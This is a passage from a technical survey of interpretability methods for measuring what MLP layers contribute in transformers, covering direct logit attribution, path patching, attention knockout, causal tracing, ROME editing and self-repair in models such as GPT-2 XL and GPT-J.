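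Direct logit attribution calculates what each write adds to the logits, using values from one ordinary run. Let $u$ be the unembedding vector of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", and let $C(v)$ be the vector $v$ with the mean of its entries subtracted. With the final LayerNorm written out, the logit difference at the last position is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(u \odot \gamma)^\top C(r_L) + u^\top \beta$$

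Because $r_L$ is the sum of the embedding and all the writes, and $C$ is linear, each write has its own term. For the MLP layer of block $\ell$ it is

$$\mathrm{DLA}(m_\ell) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(u \odot \gamma)^\top C(m_\ell)$$

The method holds $\sigma$ at its value from the run, which is called freezing the normalisation. The terms for the embedding and all the writes, plus the constant $u^\top \beta$, then add up exactly to the logit difference. One run therefore gives a score for every MLP layer and every attention head.

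These scores add up exactly to the logit difference, but they don't exactly predict how it would change if a write were removed. Suppose an MLP layer contributes 6 before the division by $\sigma$, everything else contributes 4, and $\sigma$ is 2. The logit difference is 5, and the MLP layer's share is 3. If removing the layer's write lowers $\sigma$ to 1.6, the logit difference becomes 4 / 1.6 = 2.5, so the true direct effect is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. The errors that Baroni and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small arose this way.

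Direct logit attribution also compares each write with zero, so an MLP layer's score includes the effect of its output bias and of anything else it writes on every prompt. Subtracting the same layer's score on a contrasting prompt removes this constant part. The method also scores only writes at the final position, so it leaves out an MLP write at "Tower".

If a later attention layer carries such a write to the final position, attention receives the credit. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". To measure what such a head adds to the logits, they passed the token's embedding through MLP0, then through the head's matrices and the unembedding:

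$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ and $W_U$ are the embedding and unembedding matrices, and $W_{OV}$ combines the head's matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$. Direct logit attribution would assign the whole result to the head, although the head transforms a vector that MLP0 computed.

Looking up which token a write promotes most can also be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) gives an example from a one-layer transformer without normalisation, where the logits are an exact sum of three contributions. The model must complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The direct contribution from the current token most favours " Mrs", the attention contribution most favours "ely", and the MLP contribution most favours "ATION", but "E" is the one continuation that all three score fairly highly. Someone who looked only at the MLP layer's top token would conclude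 that the layer mainly promotes a different word. Scoring a chosen pair of answers avoids this mistake for that pair.

### Path patching and the greater-than circuit

Path patching changes what one component sends to one destination without changing what it sends elsewhere. Wang and colleagues introduced it in their work on the John and Mary task. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) applied it to MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the year task, with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17".

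Their contrasting prompts replace the last two digits of the start year with "01". To measure the direct effect of MLP 10, they gave the final step of the model MLP 10's write from the "01" prompt, while block 11 still received the original write. The stream before the final normalisation becomes

$$r_L + (m'_{10} - m_{10})$$

where $m'_{10}$ is the write on the "01" prompt. The model then normalises this sum afresh, so the result includes the change in $\sigma$ that direct logit attribution leaves out. To test the route from MLP 8 through MLP 10, the researcher instead changes only what MLP 10 reads, lets MLP 10 recompute its write, and passes the new write on.

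The score was the total probability of two-digit years above the start year minus the total probability of the other two-digit years. GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. After the patch, a component that normally promotes years above 32 will instead promote years above 01, which lowers the score.

Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using 490 prompts. The components with the largest direct effects were MLPs 8 to 11 and one attention head in block 9. MLP 11 depended mostly on MLPs 8 to 10, and MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 depended on MLP 8 and the block 9 head. MLP 8 depended on six heads in blocks 5 to 8, two of them in block 8. At the final position, the heads in the circuit attend to the last two digits of the start year, which an MLP layer at that position cannot access directly.

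The researchers then compared the direct effect of three of these MLP layers with their effect through the other MLP layers in the circuit.

| Layer | Drop in performance, direct route only | Drop in performance, through later MLP layers only |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 has only a direct effect, since no layer follows it. Part of the trend comes from the layers' positions, because three later MLP layers can pass on MLP 8's output but only one can pass on MLP 10's. The two drops for a layer may not add up to its total effect, since the score depends on probabilities.

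Multiplying each layer's output by the unembedding matrix shows its direct contribution to the logits. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises mainly the first 50 or so of these. MLP 8 mostly marks the start year itself, which is a wrong answer. The layers that compute the comparison rely on MLP 8, so its direct contribution alone doesn't show its usefulness.

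This multiplication ignores normalisation, so Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis of MLP 10's neurons with path patching and found essentially the same patterns, with different magnitudes. Most of the layer's 3,072 neurons had almost no direct effect. None of the important ones computes "greater than" alone, because a neuron's activity can only scale a fixed pattern of logits. Together, the ten most important neurons roughly computed the comparison.

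To test the whole circuit, the researchers gave the rest of the model input from the "01" prompts, and the score fell only from 81.7% to 72.7%. When they instead gave the circuit the "01" input and the rest of the model the original, the score was −36.6%, which means the model preferred wrong years. The circuit is therefore largely sufficient and clearly necessary for this task, though Li and Janson's search later found circuits that matched the full model more closely.

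The set of relevant MLP layers also changes with the prompt. For a rising list of years, such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679", followed by a start year and "17", the circuit recovered only 67.8% of the original performance. Adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%. The model also uses the circuit on prompts where it leads to a wrong answer. For "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model assigns more probability to years after 32, even though the start year cannot be later than the end year.

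Hanna and colleagues also traced the circuit back to the position of the start year. The heads that read from this position depend on what MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in block 0 write there. So for this task, early MLP layers process the year, attention copies it to the final position, and late MLP layers make the comparison.

This detail requires many tests, because even GPT-2 small has far more edges than components, and many more routes that combine several edges. Working backwards keeps the number of tests manageable, but it can miss a component whose effect is spread thinly over many routes. Measuring a direct effect also holds later layers at their original values, which hides how those layers would compensate for an ablation.

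### Blocking attention between positions

Only attention can move what an MLP layer writes at the token "Tower" to the token "in". Geva and colleagues tested where this happens by blocking attention from the final position to the subject, a method they call attention knockout.

A head computes a score for each position it may read and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. To stop position $i$ from reading position $j$, the researcher adds $M_{ij} = -\infty$ to the score in every head of the layer:

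$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + M_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik} + M_{ik}}}$$

The weight $A_{ij}$ becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they add up to one. If a head at "in" gave weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three positions, blocking the first would change the others to 0.75 and 0.25. The head therefore loses the information from one position and takes more from the rest, which may contribute to the damage.

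Geva and colleagues blocked windows of 9 layers in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts for each model. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation (such as "is in"), lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation apparently reaches the final position before information about the subject does.

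The method does not directly measure what an MLP layer adds. It shows the depth at which attention carries information from the subject to the final position, and MLP outputs at the subject after this depth have little chance to affect the answer. A small drop is weaker evidence because information from "Tower" can avoid the blocked connection by moving first to "is" and then to "in", or can pass through layers outside the blocked window.

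Geva and colleagues zeroed either the MLP writes or the attention writes at the subject's last token, ten layers at a time, to find out which layers prepare the subject's information. They multiplied the stream at that token by the unembedding matrix and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the intact models this share rose to nearly 50%. They concluded that early MLP layers are the main source of these related words. Attention heads in the upper layers then usually extract the answer, so direct logit attribution would credit those heads for information that MLP layers had prepared. Counting related words may miss some of what the MLP layers do, since a vector can contain information that doesn't show up as related words.

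### Causal tracing

The best-known attempt to separate the contribution of MLP layers from that of attention is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". For each prompt, they corrupted the subject with noise ten times and copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted runs.

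The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues call this difference, which they give as 18.6 percentage points, the total effect of corrupting the subject. They call the rise in probability after restoring an internal value that value's indirect effect, because the subject's influence passes through it. In the terms used for the one-block model, this rise is the total effect of a denoising patch, since it includes effects through both the direct route to the output and later layers.

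| Restored values | Position | Peak | Rise in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last subject token | Layer 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP writes, ten layers | Last subject token | Around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention writes, ten layers | Last subject token | Not given | 1.6 |
| Attention writes, ten layers | Last prompt token | Around layer 32 | 8.0 |

The 8.0 follows from the paper's appendix, which gives a probability of 16.5% after restoring attention there. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the residual stream at layer 15, which would be a rise of only 6.5 points instead of 8.7, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

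Restoring one vector at the subject's last token recovered nearly half of the lost probability, even though the earlier subject tokens remained corrupted. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, but not at the subject. At the subject's last token, MLP writes had about four times the effect of attention writes. Attention had a larger effect at the end of the prompt than MLP layers had at the subject. The experiment therefore supports a division of labour by position, not the general claim that MLP layers matter more than attention.

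The figures for MLP and attention writes come from restoring ten consecutive layers together. Restoring one layer at a time generally had a negligible effect, which Meng and colleagues take as a sign that the information builds up over several layers. A peak "around layer 17" therefore refers to a window from layer 13 to layer 22, and the effect of 6.6 points came from restoring all ten MLP layers in that window, not from any single layer.

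Averages also hide differences between prompts. With "Windows Media Player", the word "Windows" was decisive for naming the manufacturer, rather than the last word of the name. When the researchers chose the best window and position separately for each prompt, restoring MLP writes raised the probability to 23.6% on average, compared with 19.4% for attention writes. Choosing the maximum each time inflates both figures.

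### Severed runs

A restored vector at the subject's last token may affect the answer because it already contains the necessary information, or because later MLP layers at that token use it to produce the information. To distinguish these possibilities, Meng and colleagues repeated the restoration while preventing the MLP layers from responding:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every MLP write at the subject's last token.
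2. Run it again and restore the clean residual stream at that token after one chosen layer.
3. Hold all later MLP writes at that token at their saved corrupted values, and let the rest of the model recompute.

The researchers call this severing the MLP layers. The difference between the effects of restoration with and without severing is the part that depends on the MLP layers' response. In the one-block model, restoring attention's write of 2 in the corrupted run gives an output of 5. With the MLP layer held at its corrupted value of 0, the output is 2, so the MLP layer's response accounts for the other 3.

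When Meng and colleagues severed the MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the MLP layers had already made their contribution by the higher layers. Severing the attention layers instead produced no such change. The paper plots these results but does not give numbers for the gaps.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on GPT-J with 501 facts in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Severing the MLP layers again greatly reduced the causal effect, though the reduction was smaller after layer 8. Severing attention left the effect unchanged. The attention result was more surprising than in GPT-2 XL, because restoring attention outputs in GPT-J's earliest layers had a strong effect at the same token. The researchers think that early attention assembles the words of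 the subject's name and that MLP layers then recall facts about the subject.

The severed runs are good evidence that an early vector at the subject's last token affects the answer through later MLP layers at that token. They also help narrow down which layers matter, because the gap shrinks once the restored vector comes from a layer after those layers. Since the test holds all later MLP layers fixed at once, it cannot show what any one of them contributes.

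The results also do not prove that the MLP layers store the facts. In the one-block model, the MLP layer only multiplies what attention supplies, yet severing the MLP layer still removes 3 of the 5. A real MLP layer that amplifies a signal, or converts it into a form that later heads can use, would produce a similar gap.

The saved MLP outputs may also disrupt later layers, because the model computed them from a subject with added noise. Severing attention inserts corrupted values too and had little effect, which is some evidence against this. But the corrupted attention values may have been closer to the ones they replaced.

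One reason to expect this is that only the vector at the last subject token is clean after the restoration. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", attention at "Tower" still reads a corrupted "Eiffel", as in the corrupted run. Its output can therefore change only in response to the restored vector at "Tower", and severing attention removes only this change. Attention may have brought essential information from "Eiffel" in the clean run, but the restored vector already contains whatever arrived before the chosen layer. The test shows that attention at "Tower" contributes little more after the restoration, but it doesn't rule out that attention helped build the vector.

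The result also depends on which words the researcher corrupts. In *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023) corrupted the words for the relation instead of the subject in 1,207 prompts for GPT-2 XL. Severing the MLP layers still reduced the effect of early and middle layers, but severing attention in layers 10 to 20 now made a clear difference too.

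In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found a case where severing gave a different result from two other tests. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention writes at the subject's last token had a large effect, and zeroing them did clear damage. Yet severing the attention layer with the most concentrated effect reduced the restoration effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. They suggest that information takes other routes when one attention layer is unavailable. The corrupted neighbouring tokens could also explain the small reduction, since they leave attention with little clean information to pass on.

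## Factual recall, where MLP localisation has been tested most

In 2022, Meng and colleagues concluded from causal tracing that middle MLP layers recall a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, while the model processes the last token of the subject. They added noise to the subject, restored ten layers at a time, and used the probability of the answer as the score. Other researchers have since changed each of these choices, mostly in the same model, GPT-2 XL.

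### A different subject instead of noise

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", whose answer is "Kyoto". Each prompt was the clean prompt in one experiment and the corrupted prompt in another. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0%, with an average logit difference of 6.85 between the two answers.

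Zhang and Nanda restored MLP writes at the subject's last token, five adjacent layers at a time. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, close to the layer 17 that Meng and colleagues reported. When they replaced it with another subject, the peak hardly stood out, whether they scored the patches by probability or by logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement. GPT-2 large, a smaller model from the same family, showed a similar contrast. The effect was also high in the first three layers, which Zhang and Nanda attribute to MLP0's influence on GPT-2's output in any task.

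The two corruption methods use different scales, but this alone would not produce the gap. Each prompt serves as both the clean and the corrupted prompt, so if the clean logit difference averages 6.85, the corrupted one averages −6.85 under replacement, and full recovery is a change of 13.7. Noise favours no particular wrong answer, so if we assume it leaves a logit difference of zero, full recovery is a change of only 6.85. A layer that adds 1 to the logit difference on the clean prompt would add −1 on the replacement prompt and nothing under noise. Restoring its clean output would therefore change the logit difference by 2 out of 13.7 under replacement and 1 out of 6.85 under noise, which is about 15% in both cases.

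If the model's writes simply added up, the two methods would give peaks of roughly the same height. The difference in height must come largely from interactions between layers or from the abnormal inputs that noise creates, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

Noise does not exaggerate peaks in every task. Zhang and Nanda also patched single MLP layers in GPT-J at the final token of arithmetic prompts. For addition and subtraction, with numbers up to 250, replacing the numbers concentrated the effect up to four times as sharply as adding noise. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. The factual recall result is still a reason to distrust the height of the peak at layer 16, but no correction factor carries over from one task to another.

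### The score and the importance of the last subject token

The claim about token position depends heavily on which score is used. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at every position in GPT-2 XL, again in windows of five layers, and summed the effects over all layers. They divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio with logit difference | Ratio with probability |
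|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 1.22 | 4.33 |
| Noise | 0.77 | 1.74 |

The last token dominates when probability is the score. With the logit difference, it leads only slightly under replacement, and the middle tokens have a larger total effect under noise. The same tendency appeared with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

The shape of the softmax is a likely explanation. Suppose the model chooses between only two answers and the corrupted run has a logit difference of −4, so the right answer has a probability of 1.8%. A patch at a middle token that adds 1 to the logit difference raises the probability to 4.7%, a gain of 2.9 percentage points. A patch at the last token that adds 2 raises it to 11.9%, a gain of 10.1 points. The last-token effect is twice as large in logits but about 3.4 times as large in probability.

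If the corrupted logit difference is −1, the probability starts at 26.9% and the same two patches raise it by 23.1 and 46.2 points, a ratio of 2. The exaggeration is therefore greatest when corruption makes the right answer very improbable. Replacement usually lowers the right answer's probability more than noise does. On the John and Mary task, for example, the right name had a probability of 3% under replacement and 13% under noise. The table is consistent with this explanation, because changing from logit difference to probability multiplies the ratio by about 3.5 under replacement and about 2.3 under noise.

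The totals in the table include the first three layers, where the effects are large for reasons that may have little to do with factual recall. The totals therefore do not measure the middle layers alone, but they do show that the choice of score can change how important each token appears.

The choice of score can also create a peak across layers. Stolfo and colleagues studied arithmetic with a score equal to the change in the correct answer's probability divided by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. When Zhang and Nanda repeated this using prompts corrupted by replacing the numbers, they found an extremely pronounced peak and traced it to the tiny denominator. If the corrupted probability is 0.1%, a patch that raises it to 1.1% scores 10 and one that raises it to 0.6% scores 5, although the resulting probabilities differ by only half a percentage point.

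### How a window of layers can create a peak

Meng and colleagues restored ten layers together because restoring one at a time had almost no effect. Zhang and Nanda tested how this choice changes the plot of effect by layer. When they patched each MLP layer alone at the subject's last token, they found only a weak peak at layer 15. They then summed the single-layer effects over windows of five neighbouring layers (layers 2 to 6 for layer 4, for example) and compared each sum with the effect of patching the same layers together.

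| Layers in the window | Peak of the joint patch, as a multiple of the peak of the sums |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

These figures use noise as the corruption and probability as the score, as in the original experiment. Across the other combinations of corruption, score and window size, the joint patch typically peaked at least 20% higher than the sum.

Several mechanisms can produce the excess. For example, if a researcher restores only layer 15, layer 16 still reads a largely corrupted stream and may write an output that counteracts the restored value. Patching layers 13 to 17 together prevents this within those layers because it fixes all five MLP outputs at their clean values.

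Layers may also have an effect only in combination. In the earlier AND example, restoring either of two MLP layers alone has no effect, so their separate effects sum to zero. Restoring a window that covers both layers still produces a peak, at a depth where no single layer has any effect.

When effects are measured as changes in probability, the joint effect of several layers can exceed the sum of their separate effects even if the layers do not interact. In the earlier three-token example, two MLP writes each add 2 to the logit of "Paris". Either write alone raises the probability of "Paris" by about 9 percentage points, but together they raise it by 45, which is 2.5 times the sum of the separate effects. Measuring in probability cannot fully explain the excess in GPT-2 XL, because the excess also appeared when effects were measured by logit difference.

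Using a window of layers also makes the position of a peak less precise. If only layer 12 matters, all ten of the ten-layer windows that contain it score equally, so the curve has a plateau ten layers wide.

A window can also move the peak near the ends of the network, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Layers are numbered from zero here, but from one in their paper. A ten-layer window centred on layer 0 covers only layers 0 to 4 because there are no layers below it to restore, while the window for layer 4 covers layers 0 to 9. The window for layer 4 therefore restores five more layers, which favours layer 4 over the layers below it. With smaller windows, the peaks of many individual facts moved from layer 4 towards layer 0, and from layer 23 towards layer 27.

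Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

### Tracing with an optimal constant

In 2024, Li and Janson repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with a different way of removing the subject. Instead of adding noise to the subject's token embeddings, they replaced the embeddings with a constant that they had fitted by gradient descent. Their score is the share of the lost probability that restoring a component $A$ recovers:

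$$\mathrm{AIE}(A) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ p_{\text{clean}} - p_A)\big]}{\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{clean}}] - \mathbb{E}[p_{\text{corrupted}}]}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{clean}}$ and $p_{\text{corrupted}}$ are the probabilities of the right answer in the clean and corrupted runs, and $p_A$ is its probability after the clean value of $A$ is patched into the corrupted run. The inner maximum prevents a component from scoring higher for making the answer more probable than it was in the clean run. The outer operation in the printed formula is a minimum, which must be a mistake, because every component that recovered part of the answer's probability would then score zero.

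The researchers fitted the constants on 60% of the facts and tested them on the other 40%. On the test facts, the right answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Noise may have lowered the probability less because it is added to the original embedding, which remains part of the sum.

For MLP layers in windows of five, the two methods disagree mainly about the last subject token.

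| Corruption | Clean MLP writes at all subject tokens | At the last subject token only | Last token as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 33.8% | 19.3% | 57% |
| Optimal constant | 35.2% | 11.1% | 32% |

Restoring MLP outputs at all the subject tokens recovers about a third of the lost probability with either noise or the constant. The last subject token alone accounts for more than half of that recovery under noise, but less than a third with the constant. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the last subject token is not uniquely important, and suggest that earlier subject tokens matter more than researchers had assumed.

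The missing 68% can't all be attributed to the earlier tokens, because effects at different positions need not add up and restoring a whole subject replaces more vectors (20 instead of five for a four-token subject). Both methods restore the same vectors, however, so the fall in the last token's share from 57% to 32% comes from the change of corruption. This fall is consistent with Zhang and Nanda's logit-difference results, where the middle tokens' totals were close to or above the last token's. The two experiments changed different methodological choices, and both reduced the last token's lead.

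The constant raised some scores and lowered others. At the final token of the prompt, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, whereas no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% under noise. For windows centred on attention layers 15 to 23, the average fell from 7.0% under noise to 1.7% with the constant. The constant therefore sharpened attention's late peak, but it reduced the MLP effect at the last subject token. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each had effects above 8% individually, so windows were partly unnecessary for attention.

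The comparison is complicated because Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for each component they restored, choosing the one that made the restored run perform best. The constant is the same for every subject, so it cannot supply the answer to a particular prompt, but it can put the rest of the model into a state that makes better use of the restored outputs. A high score therefore shows how much of the answer the model can get from those outputs under favourable conditions, and these conditions differ between components.

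### Editing the layers that tracing finds

If a particular MLP layer stores a fact, changing its weights would seem to be the natural way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME, on this reasoning. It adds a rank-one matrix to the output weights of one MLP layer:

$$W_{\text{out}}' = W_{\text{out}} + u v^\top$$

ROME edits an MLP layer selected from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. If the layer's neuron activities are $h$, the edit adds $u\,(v^\top h)$ to the layer's output. ROME chooses $v$ so that $v^\top h$ is large at the last token of the edited fact's subject and small elsewhere, and $u$ so that the changed output leads to the new answer.

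They also compared these averages with editing success averaged over facts. Two averages can peak at the same depth even if the facts with strong tracing effects at a layer are no easier to edit there. Hase and colleagues therefore tested the relation fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and changed each one to a false answer, editing at one of nine layers each time: 0, 4, 5, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 or 27. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score,

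$$\frac{p'(\text{false}) - p(\text{false})}{1 - p(\text{false})}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the false answer before and after the edit. For tracing, they restored five MLP layers at a time under noise and recorded the largest effect at any token. Many facts had their strongest effects in layers 0 to 2 or 15 to 19, outside the range of layers 3 to 8 that the editing methods normally change.

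The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 5, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The researchers then predicted editing success from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, or from both. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in success that each prediction explains.

| Edit and measure of success | Layer only | Tracing effect only | Both |
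|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, original prompt | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| ROME, paraphrased prompts | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, original prompt | 0.756 | 0.062 | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuning five layers to give the true answer despite noise | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

The top row is weaker evidence than it seems. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 5 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Nearly all the variation therefore comes from the last layer, where ROME works less well, so there is little left for tracing to predict. The paraphrase scores largely avoid this problem. The choice of layer explains only 28% of their variation, leaving most of it unexplained, yet adding the tracing effect raises the figure by only 2.4 percentage points.

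Hase and colleagues also looked for an editing task that would match tracing better. They tried erasing the true answer, making it more probable, and changing the answer to the model's output under noise. The task closest to tracing added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the true answer anyway. It produced the largest gain from tracing, 3.2 points (bottom row of the table). Even so, editing a fixed early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer for each fact.

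The finding held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for tracing effects measured only at the last subject token. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a mismatch between the edited and the traced layers should have mattered most. The researchers also tried ablation, zeroing the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens five layers at a time. The share of the answer's probability that this removed was also nearly uncorrelated with editing success.

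### What a successful edit can tell

The results are consistent if tracing and editing measure different things. A patch restores the layer's output from the clean run, $W_{\text{out}} h + b_{\text{out}}$. Its effect depends on the layer's weights and on the clean activations $h$, which earlier layers helped to produce. An edit changes $W_{\text{out}}$ and leaves the layer's input alone. A layer could therefore have a large patching effect even if it only amplifies a fact retrieved earlier. An edit could also work well for adding a new answer at a layer that had nothing to do with the original fact.

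Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, an edit to one layer could override what another layer writes. Suppose layer 10 writes a vector that adds 3 to the logit of "Paris". An edit to layer 5 that adds 8 to the logit of "Rome" would change the answer without touching layer 10, if the later layers pass the new signal on. Hase and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind, that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. They still find this surprising, because earlier work showed that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters the stream.

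A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer held the original fact. For the same reason, poor agreement with editing results does not refute causal tracing. Hase and colleagues regard tracing as a reasonable way to find where the model's activations carry factual information. They also credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, though nobody had tested that link fact by fact.

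Hase and colleagues also concluded, more broadly, that better mechanistic understanding may not always help people change a model's behaviour. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object to this in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*. They argue that the problem is looking only at MLP weights, and that understanding the whole circuit, including attention, would lead to better control. They propose this as a direction for research and do not demonstrate an edit based on the whole circuit. The fact-by-fact results are compatible with their view, since Hase and colleagues edited only MLP layers.

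### The same pattern on grammar

Niu and colleagues also asked whether the pattern in causal tracing is specific to facts. They traced prompts in which the model must choose a grammatical form, such as "are" instead of "is" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". In the original averages for facts, MLP layers have their effect early, at the subject, and attention has its effect late, at the end of the prompt. The researchers could not make out this division in the grammar prompts.

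The lack of this division in grammatical prompts might by itself support the original account, since a mechanism for recalling facts need not operate in grammar. But Niu and colleagues report that many factual prompts lack the division too. This is a bigger problem for the account, because it means that the average describes a tendency and not a procedure the model follows for every fact. Meng and colleagues had already found exceptions such as "Windows Media Player". It is unclear how common these exceptions are, because Niu and colleagues judge the traces by their appearance and do not define a threshold for when a division is present.

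Niu and colleagues also found that ROME edits generalise poorly. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still produced "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". After another edit, the model sent people with a "toothache" to a lawyer but still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. The researchers conclude that MLP layers store patterns of which tokens follow which, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

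ROME's formula may explain why these edits fail. The edit takes effect only when $v^\top h$ is large, which happens at the last token of the edited subject. In a prompt that begins "Ottawa is the capital of", "Canada" has not occurred yet, so nothing activates the edit. "Tooth pain" ends in a different token from "toothache" and may produce quite different neuron activities. The failures are good evidence that one edited association is narrower than what people mean by knowing a fact, but weaker evidence about where an unedited model retrieves the fact, because a model could store the two directions of a relation separately, each in MLP layers.

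An effect localised to individual neurons can also explain little of a model's behaviour. In BERT, Niu and colleagues used gradients to find two MLP neurons, in layers 9 and 10, that distinguish singular determiners such as "this" from plural ones such as "these". Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words in general, including "two" and "several", and even of "scattered", which often precedes a plural noun but doesn't require one. Yet editing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong forms. An experiment that measured only probabilities would miss that the rest of the network usually made the right choice without these neurons.

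### Which parts of the claim survive

The claim is best supported for MLP layers as a group in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs over the whole subject recovers about a third of the lost probability, whether the subject is corrupted with noise or an optimal constant. The severed runs of 2022 add evidence that MLP layers at the last subject token contribute something that attention there does not. This result may not extend to all newer models, because Choe and colleagues found in 2025 that early attention at the same token also had a large effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

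The claim about depth is less secure. The peak near layer 16 is clear when researchers corrupt the subject with noise and restore a window of layers, but weak when they replace the subject with another or restore one layer at a time. The special role of the last subject token depends largely on the metric. With the logit difference, that token has at most a slight lead over the middle subject tokens. Even with probability, its share of the recovery fell when an optimal constant replaced the noise. To attribute a fact to one MLP layer, a researcher would need to find a strong effect for that layer alone, using a replaced subject and the logit difference. None of the experiments on GPT-2 XL found such an effect in the middle layers.

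## How later layers change what an ablation shows

Intervening on a single MLP layer often changes the model's answer very little, as in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. This is weak evidence that the layer contributes little, because later layers compute their outputs from the altered residual stream. If their new outputs offset part of the damage, researchers call this self-repair.

### A contribution of 3 that measures as 1

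Suppose a component adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and removing it makes a later layer add 2 more than before. The logit falls by only 1. The component's direct effect is 3, but the ablation reports its total effect, which is 1. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE} = -1 - (-3) = 2$$

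Here $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in what the component itself adds to the logit. A researcher needs both measurements to see the gap.

The later layer's extra 2 can arise in two ways. In the table, the rest of the model contributes 4.

| Case | Later layer, intact | Later layer, after ablation | Logit, intact | Logit, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 2 | 3 + 0 + 4 = 7 | 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 |
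| Erasure | −2 | 0 | 3 − 2 + 4 = 5 | 0 + 0 + 4 = 4 |

Suppose a component adds 3 to an output score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 1 because a later layer's contribution rises by 2. In the backup case, the later layer starts contributing only once the component is gone. The intact model got the full 3 from the component, so the ablation understates its role. In the erasure case, the later layer was already cancelling 2 of the 3 and stops when the component is removed. The ablation then correctly measures the component's net contribution as 1. The later layer's contribution in the intact run distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 for backup and −2 for erasure.

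### Compensation in factual recall

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for this gap in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For every attention and MLP layer, they measured the direct and total effects at the final token on the logit of the model's top answer. They used direct logit attribution to measure the direct effect, and resample ablation with replacement activations from 15 other prompts to measure the total effect.

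Ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use its output. The researchers therefore expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects. For most layers and prompts, the total effects were smaller, and the two measures correlated well only in the late layers.

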